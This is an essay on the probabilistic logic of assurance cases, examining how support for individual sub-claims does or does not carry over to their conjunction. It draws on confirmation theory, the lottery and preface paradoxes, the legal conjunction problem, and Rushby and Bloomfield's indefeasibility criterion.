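To identify the parts of a claim, Gemes's definition requires a set of basic sentences, Schurz's requires a language, and Yablo's requires an account of what makes claims true. An engineer can supply these by asking what the claim's terms cover and how the system could fail.

The first parts to look for are the cases that the claim's terms cover. "The oracle is sound" covers both the changed and the unchanged requirements, and "the brakes work in all weathers" covers ice as well as rain. If the claim could be false in one case and true in the others, each case needs its own conjunct.

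The ways the system can fail then show which parts need a separate check. The pump in the cooling system can fail while the valve works, so "the pump works" has to be a conjunct. Suppose a developer instead divides "both work" into an equivalent pair of claims, "at least one works" and "the two are in the same condition, both working or both broken". The valve test supports both conjuncts, raising the first from 97.5% to 99.95% and the second from 50% to about 94%. Both are now very likely, although nobody has tested the pump. A reviewer who starts from a list of failures will notice that no evidence addresses the pump.

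This also gives a reason to stop dividing a claim. A pump has a motor, a seal and a power supply, each with parts of its own. If running the pump under load would probably expose a fault in any of them, the engineer can leave "the pump works" undivided. If the test would miss a slow leak, "the seal will last" needs its own conjunct and its own evidence. The list of possible failures may be incomplete, so the argument needs a side-claim that the list is complete.

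A failure can also matter when the philosophers' definitions don't count the claim that rules it out as a separate part. Let H be "the pressure is normal" and E be "the gauge reads normal". "H or not-E" is false only when the gauge reads normal and the pressure isn't. Gemes, Schurz and Yablo have good reasons for not treating this claim as a part of H, but an engineer still has to consider that the gauge might be stuck.

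In an assurance case, the conditional belongs to the step from the measured claim, "the gauge read normal", to the useful claim, "the pressure was normal". The reading can't support this step, but calibration records or a second gauge could. If the engineer adds the second gauge's reading to the evidence, there is a new conditional, which is false if both gauges read normal and the pressure is still too high. The arithmetic never removes the last such conditional, so she has to ask whether both gauges could credibly be wrong at once, for example because of a blocked pipe that feeds them both.

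## Is support for every conjunct enough to support the conjunction?

An engineer who splits a claim into conjuncts and finds evidence for each of them may still have no support for the whole claim. The evidence can make every conjunct more probable while showing that they can't all be true.

Let A be "the card is the Ace of Spades or the Ace of Hearts", and let B be "the card is the Ace of Spades or the Ace of Diamonds". Each is true of two cards in 52, so each has a prior probability of 1/26. We then learn that the card is a red Ace. It is either the Ace of Hearts, which makes A true, or the Ace of Diamonds, which makes B true, so each claim now has a probability of 1/2. But "A and B" is false, because it is true only of the Ace of Spades, which is black.

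The principle that fails here is that evidence confirming each of two claims also confirms their conjunction. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* calls this the conjunction condition. It can also fail for ordinary inspection reports. Suppose two valves each have a 30% chance of being sound, independently of one another, and an inspector reports that exactly one is sound. The report raises each valve's chance of being sound to 50%, but it lowers the chance that both are sound from 9% to zero.

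### Carnap's chess tournament

A conjunction can also become less probable without becoming impossible. Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance*, presents an example of Carnap's in which ten people play in a chess tournament, each with the same chance of winning:

| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

We learn that a man won. Three of the five men are local and three are juniors, so "a local player won" and "a junior won" both become more probable. But only one of the five men is a local junior, so "a local junior won" becomes less probable. Salmon remarks that a scientist's evidence could similarly support gravitational attraction between objects on Earth, and between pairs of bodies that include a planet or star, but count against the universal law of gravitation.

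Evidence can also support a conjunction while counting against both conjuncts. This happens in the same tournament if we learn that a woman won, because two of the five women are local juniors and the other three are neither local nor junior.

| | Prior | If a man won | If a woman won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local player won | 1/2 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| A junior won | 1/2 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| A local junior won | 3/10 | 1/5 | 2/5 |

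The reason is that a conjunction's probability depends on more than the probabilities of its conjuncts:

P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B)

Learning that a man won adds 1/10 to the probability of "local" and 1/10 to that of "junior". But it adds 3/10 to the probability of "local or junior", which becomes certain because no man is a senior from out of town. The probability of the conjunction therefore changes by 1/10 + 1/10 − 3/10, or −1/10. The evidence shows that at least one conjunct is true, but that isn't a reason to think that both are.

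Another way to write the probability of a conjunction suggests a check that a reviewer could make:

P(A and B | E) = P(A | E) × P(B | A and E)

If the evidence supports A, and does not count against B when we assume that A is true, then it supports "A and B". The chess example fails the second condition. If the winner is local, the probability that the winner is a junior is 3/5, but it falls to 1/3 when we learn that a man won. Reviewers would catch the problem if they assessed each conjunct assuming the earlier ones are true, as Rushby already allows.

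Reviewers also have to consider all the evidence together. In the same tournament, "the winner is local" and "the winner is a junior" each raise the probability that a man won from 1/2 to 3/5. Together they lower it to 1/3, since only one of the three local juniors is a man. Two teams could therefore each report a favourable result without noticing that the results together count against the claim.

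### When a failed test supports everything it tested

Salmon applies the same reasoning to failed experiments. Scientists can rarely test a hypothesis alone, because they must also assume, for example, that their instruments work. A failed prediction then shows only that the hypothesis and the assumptions aren't all true. In Salmon's story, a scientist named Smith tells his wife after such a failure that the result confirmed his hypothesis, and it also confirmed his assumptions.

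Evidence can support each conjunct and still rule out the conjunction, as Salmon shows with a different set of ten players. Three are local, three are juniors, and the only local junior is a woman. Of the five men, two are local and two others are juniors. Learning that a man won raises the probability that the winner is local from 30% to 40%, and does the same for the probability that the winner is a junior, but it rules out that the winner is both.

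Smith could do this only because his hypothesis, his assumptions or both were fairly improbable to begin with. Once evidence shows that two claims can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the evidence can raise both only if they added up to less than 1 before. If engineers were already confident in both a sensor and their test rig, a result showing that they can't both be working must lower their confidence in at least one. One might therefore hope that requiring every conjunct to be highly probable would solve the problem.

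### High probability for every conjunct

When there are many claims, strong support for each one may not carry over to their conjunction. Suppose someone draws a card from a full deck, and for each of the 52 cards we consider the claim that it was not the one drawn. Each claim has a probability of 51/52, or about 98%. But the 52 claims can't all be true, because one of the cards was drawn.

In this example, no evidence has raised the probability of any of the claims. But requiring such evidence, in addition to a high probability, would not solve the problem. Suppose a machine needs 100 parts, each of which independently has a 90% chance of being sound. The factory then reports that exactly one is faulty but doesn't know which. The probability that any particular part is sound rises from 90% to 99%. Every conjunct now has incremental support and a high posterior, but "all 100 parts are sound"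 is certainly false.

In 1961, the philosopher Henry Kyburg used a lottery to show that three plausible principles conflict:

- It is rational to accept any claim that is probable enough.
- If it is rational to accept each of two claims, it is rational to accept their conjunction.
- It is never rational to accept a contradiction.

In a fair lottery with enough tickets, each ticket is almost certain to lose. The principle about probability lets us accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. The principle about conjunctions then lets us accept that every ticket will lose, although we know that one will win. If we raise the threshold, the same problem arises in a larger lottery. For example, 2,000 tickets are enough for a threshold of 99.9%.

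In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, a writer has checked every statement in her long book and believes each one. But she knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some surely remain. She seems reasonable, although her beliefs can't all be true. If the book makes 300 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is only about 5%.

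An assurance case is more like the book than the lottery. We know for certain that one lottery ticket will win, and we have the same reason to expect each ticket to lose. The book might contain no mistakes, and its author has separate evidence for each statement. A developer with 300 well-supported sub-claims is in the same position as the book's author, and admitting that at least one sub-claim is probably false would not make the system any safer.

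### What philosophers have given up

Kyburg kept the principle about probability and gave up the one about conjunctions. On his view, the author may accept every statement in her book without accepting that they are all true. This view describes her state of mind rather well, but it would undermine Rushby's method of deducing the larger claim from the sub-claims. If the father accepts each of the four sub-claims about Tim but not all four together, he can't deduce that Tim is a safe driver without first judging the conjunction itself.

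Another response is to deny that high probability makes a claim acceptable. One can drop acceptance altogether and base decisions on probabilities alone. One can also add a further condition. Salmon mentions Risto Hilpinen's rule, which requires both high probability and relevant evidence, and which Hilpinen says avoids the lottery paradox. Applying both tests to each claim separately would not be enough, since all the claims about the 100 parts would pass. Some philosophers instead reject claims that rest on statistics alone, such as "this ticket will lose". That may solve the lottery paradox, but it does not solve the preface paradox, because the author has specific evidence for every statement.

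Hannes Leitgeb keeps both the rule that beliefs can be conjoined and a kind of probability threshold, but requires stability. In the basic version of his theory, a claim is stable if its probability would stay above one half no matter what compatible information we learned. Everything a person believes must follow from a single stable claim. The conjunction of her beliefs then follows from that claim too, so the conjunction is consistent and has a probability above one half.

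"It is not the Ace of Spades" is 98% probable but unstable, because learning that the card was either the Ace of Spades or the King of Hearts would lower the claim's probability to one half. The same is true for every other card, so Leitgeb's theory lets us believe none of the 52 claims and the paradox doesn't arise. But the result depends on which possibilities we distinguish. If we distinguish only "the Ace of Spades" from "some other card", we can't express the information about the King, and "it is not the Ace of Spades" becomes stable. We had the same difficulty when we tried to say which claims are parts of another.

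The theory also gives strange results for machines. Suppose a system has ten components, each with an independent 95% chance of working. The probability that all ten work is about 60%. The claim that all ten work is stable because it describes a single possibility, so any compatible information can only rule out the alternatives. Under the theory, an engineer could therefore believe that all ten work, despite a 40% chance that at least one doesn't.

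With twenty components, the probability that all work is only 36%. If we distinguish every combination of working and broken components, the only uncertain claim that is stable is that at least one component works. The engineer could no longer believe of any particular component that it works, although each is still 95% likely to. Raising the threshold above one half would prevent the belief about the ten components, but it wouldn't restore the beliefs about the twenty. Stability in this sense is therefore a poor standard for approving large systems. Indefeasibility also concerns what new information could do, but Bloomfield and Rushby limit it to credible information.

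### Two elements at 70%

Legal scholars have argued about conjunctions since the 1970s, because courts divide claims into parts called elements. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show both that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused harm. In most civil cases, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, which many scholars interpret as a probability above 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* considers two independent elements that each have a probability of 70%. Each meets the standard, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

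L. Jonathan Cohen, who made the problem famous in 1977, argued that courts consider a claim established once each of its elements is. Since each element can be probable when the whole claim isn't, he concluded that the standard of proof couldn't be a probability in the ordinary sense. According to *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017), few scholars have accepted the theory he offered instead, but many have accepted his criticism.

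The statistician Philip Dawid replied in 1987 that we should measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim rather than how probable the claim is. The usual measure of support is the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is Good's measure. Dawid held that several independent testimonies together give more support than any one of them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Rafal Urbaniak, who showed that the ratio for "A and B" can be lower than the separate ratios for A and B.

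Suppose A and B are independent and each is initially 50% likely. The evidence for A has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the evidence for B has a ratio of 2. Their probabilities rise to 90% and 67%, and the probability of "A and B" rises from 25% to 60%. The likelihood ratio for the conjunction is therefore 4.5, which is half the ratio for A but more than twice the ratio for B.

Dawid's reply therefore holds in a limited form. If each item of evidence depends only on its own element, the ratio for the conjunction is never lower than the lowest ratio for an element, so when every element reaches a required ratio, the conjunction does too. But a report that bears on both elements at once, like the report of a red Ace, can still support each element and refute the conjunction. Even a good ratio can leave the conjunction improbable. If A and B are independent, each starts at 10%, and each has evidence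 with a ratio of 9, then each rises to 50%, but the chance that both are true is only 25%.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Schwartz and Sober defend an answer that Dale Nance gave in 1986. Proving every element is necessary for winning but not sufficient, because the whole claim must also be more likely true than not. The elements serve as what they call an "entailment check". If one element falls below the threshold, so does the whole claim, and the jury can stop there. Otherwise, the jury still has to consider whether the whole claim is true.

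Whether courts already work this way depends partly on what judges tell juries. Ronald Allen and Sarah Jehl argued that most jury instructions reproduce the paradox. Schwartz and Sober disagreed after surveying model instructions from 55 American jurisdictions. They found instructions that clearly create the problem in fewer than a quarter of jurisdictions for civil cases and a third for criminal cases. They concede that some courts make the matter less clear by giving jurors forms with a separate question for each element.

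Schwartz and Sober's answer may seem harsh on plaintiffs. If a claim has four independent elements, each needs a probability of about 84% for the whole to exceed 50%, and with ten elements each needs about 93%. They reply that elements are rarely independent. If the defendant's carelessness is 95% likely given that the defendant caused the harm, causation needs a probability of only about 53% for the two together to exceed 50%. This is a good reply for most lawsuits, where the elements belong to one story and tend to support one another, but it is less reassuring for engineered systems. When two pumps share a load, for example, evidence that one will work can lower the probability that the other will, so the probability that both work may be lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

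Schwartz and Sober give a stronger argument for judging the whole, which they take from Richard Friedman. Lawyers can describe negligence as two, three or four elements without changing what the plaintiff has to show, so the division can't change how probable the claim is. But if each element only had to pass separately, the division could change who wins. A claim with a probability of 36% would fail as a single element but succeed if divided into two independent elements at 60% each. A developer could exploit a rule about sub-claims in the same way.

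### Treating elements as settled

Some scholars have tried to let the plaintiff win at 49%. Charles Nesson proposed that once jurors find an element probable, they should consider it established and put aside their remaining doubts. Rushby treats accepted sub-claims as settled facts in much the same way. Schwartz and Sober point out that Nesson's proposal amounts to rounding each probability up to 1. If the threshold is only 50%, two independent elements at 60% would establish a claim that is probably false. Rushby would presumably set much higher thresholds, but an argument can have far more than two sub-claims.

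Other scholars change the rule for combining elements. *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2017) argues for replacing ordinary probability with a logic in which statements can be partly true. In Kevin Clermont's version, as Schwartz and Sober describe it, a conjunction is as certain as its least certain conjunct, so elements at 60% and 70% give a claim at 60%. Schwartz and Sober accept that such a logic may suit vague categories, such as whether a badly drawn circle counts as a circle, but they doubt that it suits uncertainty about what happened. When a card is drawn from a deck of 52, "It is not this one" is 98% certain for each card, so Clermont's rule would make it 98% certain that the drawn card is none of them, even though it must be one of them.

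Edward Cheng keeps ordinary probability but compares the plaintiff's claim with each alternative separately. Suppose the plaintiff claims "A and B", where A and B are independent and each 70% likely. The claim then has a probability of 49%, while "A but not B" and "B but not A" have 21% each, and "neither" has 9%. The plaintiff's claim is more likely than any single alternative. But the defendant isn't liable under any of the three alternatives, and their combined probability is 51%. Urbaniak makes this objection too.

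### Comparing whole accounts

Allen and his co-authors argue that jurors compare the two sides' accounts, choose the better explanation of all the evidence, and then see whether it contains the required elements. They reject the idea that jurors measure each element against a numerical threshold. An account can win even if its probability is below 50%, as in an example from Michael Pardo and Allen where the plaintiff's account has a probability of 40% and the defendant offers two alternatives at 10% each.

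This is probably closer to how jurors think, and it avoids judging the parts in isolation. But Schwartz and Sober ask about the remaining 40%, which belongs to accounts that nobody presented. If most of those accounts favour the defendant, the plaintiff will win a claim that is probably false. Defendants also don't have to offer an account. A drug company might argue only that the plaintiff's experts used unreliable methods to link its drug to a stroke, and a jury could reasonably agree without knowing what caused the stroke.

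Schwartz and Sober also think the theory is closer to their own than its supporters admit, since it requires both a good overall account and the presence of every element. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who interpret the standard as a probability can also judge the claim as a whole, by asking how probable it is given all the evidence.

For assurance, this is the better way to judge the whole, because a safety case usually has no rival account to compete with. The alternative to "the system is safe" is that something goes wrong, which includes every possible failure, even those nobody has thought of. "All the parts work" may easily be more probable than any particular failure but less probable than at least one failure occurring.

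It is unclear how much the problem affects real verdicts. Schwartz and Sober knew of no study showing that juries reward undeserving plaintiffs because of it, and they advised against reforms until researchers had found such mistakes. More recently, Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, has studied how lay people combine the elements of legal claims, starting with the number of elements and the strength of the evidence.

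### A requirement on the parts and a requirement on the whole

A reviewer might require that evidence supports every conjunct and that the conjunction itself is probable enough given all the evidence. Each example shows what can go wrong if a reviewer imposes only one of these requirements.

| Example | The conjuncts | The conjunction | Requirement it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card is a red Ace | Each rises to 50% | Certainly false | On the whole |
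| A man wins the tournament | Each rises to 60% | Falls to 20% | On the whole |
| "Not this card", for all 52 cards | 98% each | Certainly false | On the whole |
| One faulty part in 100 | Each rises to 99% | Certainly false | On the whole |
| A book with 300 statements | 99% each | About 5% | On the whole |
| Two legal elements | 70% each | 49% | On the whole |
| A woman wins the tournament | Each falls to 40% | Rises to 40% | On the parts |
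| A tested valve and an untested pump | The pump stays at 95% | Rises to 94% | On the parts |

Requiring only that each conjunct be highly probable would add nothing to the requirement on the conjunction except a quick way to reject bad claims. If a conjunction is 94% likely, each of its conjuncts is at least 94% likely, and the untested pump easily meets that standard. The requirement on the conjuncts has to be about evidence. A reviewer should be able to say what shows that the pump works, however confident everyone already is that it does.

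## What does indefeasible support for every conjunct require?

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that assurance needs more than a high probability that the pump works, and more than "basic confirmation", in which evidence merely raises a claim's probability. When a claim supported by evidence is a conjunction, they require indefeasible support for every conjunct. By this rule, the report of an Ace can't establish "Ace of Hearts", and the valve test can't establish that the valve and the pump both work.

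Later in the same report, they give a weaker version of the rule, which requires only that some part of the evidence support each conjunct. Running the pump for ten seconds would meet this version, because it gives "the pump works" a little support. It wouldn't meet the stricter version, because the pump might still overheat after an hour, and the engineers would withdraw their claim if they learned that it had.

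They also suggest the alternative of carrying the probabilities through to the second-level claim and weighing the support there. In the card example, the report of an Ace does not support "red" at all.

This alternative fits their advice to weigh evidence against the useful claim and not just the measured one. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. This was excellent evidence for the measured claim that those planes had more damage in the fuselage, but it did not show that the fuselage needed armour, because the data left out planes that had been lost. Planes with heavy engine damage had presumably not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engines.

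Weighing support at the second level works well when someone has stated the second-level claim, as the Air Force had, but is less useful for consequences that nobody has written down. Reviewers also cannot require evidence to raise the probability of every consequence, because all evidence short of proof makes some consequence less likely. The rule for conjunctions is easier to apply, as long as reviewers can tell when support is indefeasible.

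### From knowledge to justification

The idea of indefeasibility comes from attempts to define knowledge. Rushby (2020) explains in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that philosophers since Plato had traditionally understood knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged this definition in 1963 with two counterexamples. Rushby illustrates the problem with an older example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is justified and true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

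Many philosophers responded by asking for a better kind of justification. Frank Ramsey had already proposed that justification should come from a reliable process, but then we have to say which processes are reliable. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson in 1969, and Peter Klein in 1971, developed the view that the justification must have no defeaters. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief, because learning it would remove her justification even though the belief is true.

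Misleading defeaters are a problem for this definition. In a standard example, we see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says he is away and his identical twin is in the library. If we heard this, we would no longer be justified in believing that Tom stole the book. But his mother has dementia, Tom has no twin, and he did steal it. To count our belief as knowledge, we have to say that only undefeated defeaters rule out knowledge. But a defeater's defeater might have a defeater of its own, which seems to lead to an infinite regress.

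Unlike the philosophers, Rushby adopts indefeasibility as a standard for justification alone, because knowledge also requires truth, and only someone omniscient could be sure of the truth. An assurance case meets this standard when no new information would make us withdraw our belief in the case or, "more realistically", when we can't imagine any that would. In his later work with Bloomfield, the information must also be credible.

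Alice's belief fails the philosophers' test because her clock has stopped, whether or not anyone could have suspected it. Rushby's test depends instead on what reviewers can imagine and take seriously, so an assurance case could pass it and still be wrong about the system.

### Ways to defeat an argument

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, while an undercutting defeater challenges the step that leads to it. Later writers added undermining defeaters, which challenge the evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give an example that we can use to compare the three kinds. An electrician has installed a new light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. The argument includes a side-claim that there is nothing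 else to consider.

- **Rebutting:** someone turns on the switch and the light stays off, so the claim is false.
- **Undercutting:** someone points out that a light isn't OK if it will fail next week. The bulb, the switch and the wiring may all be OK today, but it doesn't follow that the light is.
- **Undermining:** the meter that the electrician used to test the wiring was faulty. The wiring may be fine, but the reading no longer shows that it is.

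Bloomfield and colleagues develop the undercutting defeater. They answer it for the bulb with evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED, but they do not answer it for the switch or the wiring. The doubt therefore remains, and they recommend expanding the argument to cover future failures. The argument would need to change even if all three original sub-claims were true and each had good evidence.

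### From the whole to its parts

Suppose we have indefeasible support for "the valve and the pump both work", so that no credible news could make us give it up. Any news that made us give up "the pump works" would also make us give up the conjunction, since the conjunction can't be true if the pump doesn't work. So no credible news could make us give up "the pump works" either. Indefeasible support therefore passes from a conjunction to each of its conjuncts.

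The same is true of any claim H that entails a consequence C. Let t be the probability that a claim needs before we accept it, and let D be any credible new information. If our support for H is indefeasible, then:

P(C | E and D) ≥ P(H | E and D) ≥ t

On this reading, indefeasible support is threshold support that nothing we might credibly learn would remove. So, like ordinary threshold support and unlike incremental support, it carries over to what the claim entails.

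The untested pump passed under ordinary threshold support because everyone was already 95% confident in it, but it does not pass under indefeasible support. If nobody has checked the pump, "the pump has seized" is credible news that would overturn the claim, however confident the engineers are. They can address this possibility by testing the pump or citing good records of identical pumps, but not by repeating that they are 95% sure.

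The standard also requires the engineer to rule out that the pressure gauge is stuck before she relies on its reading, because learning that it was stuck would remove her only reason to believe that the pressure is normal.

How we divide a claim into conjuncts also matters less under this standard. A rule that evidence must raise the probability of every conjunct rejects any uncertain claim if we split the claim in the wrong way. But if a whole claim has indefeasible support, so does every conjunct, however we divide it. The standard also reveals the untested pump under the split that hid it, into "at least one works" and "the two are in the same condition". Once a test has shown that the valve works, news that the pump has seized would overturn the second conjunct, so support for that conjunct is not indefeasible.

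However, Rushby calls a case sound only if its justification is indefeasible and the weight of its evidence also passes a threshold. He recommends a confirmation measure for this weight, and evidence that supports a claim on such a measure does not always support what the claim entails. Reviewers therefore still have to look at the evidence for each conjunct.

### From the parts to the whole

Bloomfield and colleagues also reason in the opposite direction, concluding "by compositionality" that a whole case gives its top claim indefeasible support if every step, assumption and item of evidence in it passes scrutiny. This would follow if no doubt remained about any part, but it doesn't follow if some doubt remains about each.

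Indefeasible support does rule out the worst failures for a pair of claims. The report of a red Ace made each of two claims 50% likely, although they couldn't both be true. Two claims with indefeasible support can't conflict like this. If A has such support, then A is itself something that we might credibly learn, so B must stay above the threshold when we learn it:

P(A and B | E) = P(A | E) × P(B | A and E) ≥ t × t

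With a threshold of 99%, the conjunction of two claims is at least 98% likely. This lower bound falls as we add claims, and for 300 it is only about 5%, as it was for the long book whose author had checked every statement. Even this assumes that each claim would still be at least 99% likely after we learned that all the earlier ones are true.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect developers to remove every doubt. Developers may accept some defeaters as residual doubts if the risk is low enough, where risk combines how likely the doubt is to be justified with how much harm would follow. They group these doubts by where they arise:

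- **Deductiveness doubts** concern gaps between the sub-claims and the larger claim. For example, a system designed to withstand two faults might suffer three.
- **Evidential doubts** concern the evidence. For example, a static analyser, which checks software without running it, may give warnings that people then have to review, and they can make mistakes.
- **Interior doubts** concern whether a reasoning step is sound where the argument uses it. If developers suspect that the step is actually wrong, they have to investigate and can't leave the doubt as residual.

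If C is the claim at the top of the argument, they derive this limit on the probability that it is false:

P(not-C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

Each term is the total probability of the doubts of that kind, so every doubt that developers accept can add to the chance that the top claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the awkwardness of ignoring these doubts when they assess whether an argument is sound, since the doubts are about the very faults that the argument is meant to exclude. They justify it by requiring developers to show that the risks are insignificant, and they sort the doubts accordingly:

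| Class of doubt | Risk from one | Risk from many | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Too high | Too high | Remove it or reduce the risk |
| Minor | Acceptable | Possibly too high | Keep count and assess the total |
| Manageable | Acceptable | Acceptable at the present number and severity | May leave them |
| Negligible | Acceptable | Acceptable even if there are many | May leave them |

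The warnings that people have to review are an example of minor doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten might be acceptable, "but not 100". Suppose each reviewed warning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hiding a critical fault, and the developers will tolerate a total chance of 1 in 500. Ten warnings bring the total to about 1 in 1,000, which is acceptable, but a hundred warnings with the same individual risk bring it to about 1 in 100, which is too high. The developers could therefore accept "the code behind this warning is safe" for each of the hundred warnings and still be unable to accept "all the code is safe".

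So compositionality holds when no doubts remain, but it can fail once developers accept some. The classes of doubt are a good remedy because they require someone to look at the total, but they help only if that person sees the whole case. Otherwise, ten teams could each accept ten minor doubts of the same kind, and each think it had stayed within the limit.

Even a conjunction that is beyond doubt may not establish the claim above it. Rushby points out that we can't show an airplane is safe by showing that its wheels are safe, its rudder is safe, and so on. In another of his examples, a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, for a total of 9. The system meets its limit if whatever connects them takes no more than 1. The argument needs a side-claim about the connection, because indefeasible support for the claims about the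 three subsystems doesn't cover it.

### Why every card fails

The standard gives the right answer about the card lottery, in which each of 52 claims says that a particular card was not drawn. Each claim is about 98% likely, but nobody has any information that rules out the card it mentions. Someone could turn over the drawn card and find the Ace of Spades, which would overturn "it is not the Ace of Spades". This possibility is as credible as the corresponding one for any other card, so a reviewer who dismissed it as not credible would, to be consistent, have to dismiss all 52, including the one that is true.

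A reviewer might instead try to accept "it could be this card" as a residual doubt about each claim. Each doubt might pass as minor, since its probability is only 1/52, but the doubts could never be manageable together because their probabilities add up to 1.

Larger lotteries are harder to deal with because the doubt about each ticket is smaller. With a million tickets it is only one in a million, and engineers might well ignore a doubt that small about a component. If "credible" just means "probable enough", every claim that a ticket will lose could pass. These claims would still fail the argument from consistency, because nothing distinguishes the winning ticket from the others. But a reviewer who applied that argument to every tiny doubt would have trouble approving any system with a known failure rate. The practical answer seems to be to let developers accept tiny doubts but require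 them to keep count.

### Objections and replies

The case of Tom Grabit's mother has an equivalent in engineering. Suppose a forged report states that the pump's manufacturer has recalled it. Engineers who believed the report would withdraw their claim, even though the pump is fine. Rushby replies that a defeater doesn't count if it is itself defeated. Under the method he developed with Bloomfield, engineers who suspect a false alarm build an argument against it, and they can keep both on record for later reviewers. This works for false information that has already arrived. For information that might still arrive, "credible" has to mean something like "likely to survive investigation". If it meant only "convincing at first", the standard would be impossible to meet, because a good enough forgery could overturn almost any claim.

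A harder objection concerns doubts that nobody has thought of. Hempel raised a version of it about scientific laws. A metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature, but not if it is encased in something unyielding or if someone is hammering one end flat, and we could seemingly add exceptions forever. Rushby replies that developers should state their assumptions and give evidence that the list is complete. For hazards, this evidence would describe the method used to find them, how carefully the team applied it, and how well it has worked before. In slides for a talk, *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*, Rushby insists that this is not a trick, because reviewers can assess such evidence but not a gap of unknown size.

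This improvement makes the doubt easier to examine but doesn't necessarily reduce it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that nobody can declare a hazard analysis perfect. Rushby attributes the Fukushima nuclear meltdown to an inappropriate assessment of hazards. An argument based on such an assessment could be deductively valid and deal properly with every hazard the assessment lists, so reviewers would have to find the mistake in the assessment itself.

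The search for defeaters could also take a lot of effort, much of which would go into doubts that prove unfounded. Rushby answers that if a case is indefeasible, its developers can dismiss new objections quickly, for reasons they have already recorded. This is plausible for a finished case, but by then the developers have already done most of the searching. He also wants managers to check that proposed defeaters are relevant before anyone spends time on them.

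For less critical systems, Rushby would save money by accepting weaker evidence rather than simply dropping sub-claims, which would leave gaps in the argument. He points to DO-178C, a set of guidelines for aircraft software, which has 71 objectives for the most critical level and 69, 62 and 26 for the next three. On his approach, a cheaper case for the cooling system could use a shorter pump test but would still have to cover the pump.

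Rushby considers confirmation bias the main objection to assurance cases. People tend to look for information that supports what they already believe, and developers usually believe that their system is safe. He recommends that several reviewers with different points of view search for defeaters. This should help, but Rushby calls a case indefeasible when "we cannot imagine" anything that would overturn it, so a team with little imagination will find the standard easier to meet. The reviewers therefore need to be able to think of failures that the developers missed.

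The software tool that Bloomfield and colleagues describe may make this problem worse. In it, every step counts as sound unless someone attaches a defeater to it. They prefer this to having reviewers tick a box for each sound step, because a defeater can record why someone objects. But a step nobody has examined then looks the same as one that several people have examined and approved. For conjunctions, it would be safer to require a statement of what supports each conjunct.

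Finally, Rushby's definition of a sound case includes a threshold, so one might object that "indefeasible" sounds absolute but only means meeting an ordinary threshold. He tries to limit what the threshold covers by distinguishing "noetic" defeat, where something is wrong or missing, from "graduated" defeat, where the evidence is incomplete. More tests of the same kind won't help if the tested software isn't the software that the developers will install, but they will help if the developers have tested the right software in only some conditions. Rushby requires developers to eliminate noetic defeaters and manage graduated ones, and the threshold determines how much testing is enough.

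This distinction is useful because it stops developers from using many tests to make up for having tested the wrong thing. But the noetic side still requires some judgement, because developers have to decide when the chance that they tested the wrong software is too small to be credible.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) state that "indefeasible assurance does not amount to certainty". Some uncertainty is about the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, and some is about our knowledge of it, such as whether the evidence is really conclusive. Developers can reduce both at a cost but can't eliminate either, so they must set a threshold that balances cost and confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby add that people often set this threshold informally, if they state it at all. For a claim with many conjuncts, an unstated threshold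 is a serious omission, because reviewers can't add up the doubts developers have accepted unless they know how large each one could be.

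## How much confidence in the whole do many supported sub-claims give?

Suppose an argument needs 100 sub-claims, and reviewers are 99% confident in each of them. The probability that all 100 are true is about 37% if the sub-claims are independent, but dependence between them could make it as high as 99% or as low as zero. To judge the whole argument, reviewers therefore also need to know how the sub-claims are related.

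### Multiplying confidence and adding doubt

The probability of a conjunction is the product of the probabilities of its conjuncts, each conditional on the earlier ones. If the sub-claims are independent, we can multiply their separate probabilities. For 100 independent sub-claims, each with a probability of 99%, the probability that all are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

We can also add doubts, which doesn't require independence. Let the doubt in a claim be the probability that it is false, so that 99% confidence leaves 1% doubt. A conjunction is false if at least one of its conjuncts is false:

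P(not-(A and B)) = P(not-A) + P(not-B) − P(not-A and not-B)

The last term is never negative, so the doubt in a conjunction is at most the sum of the doubts in its conjuncts. Adams and Levine state the more general result that the uncertainty of a valid deduction's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

For 100 sub-claims at 99%, the doubts add up to 100%, so this calculation guarantees no confidence in the whole. The worst case is possible, as with the 100 machine parts of which exactly one was faulty. In the best case, the sub-claims are all true or all false together. For example, 100 devices might share a power supply that is 99% likely to work, and fail only if the power supply fails. Then the probability that they all work is 99%.

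| Confidence in each of 100 sub-claims | All true, worst case | All true, if independent | All true, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 37% | 99% |
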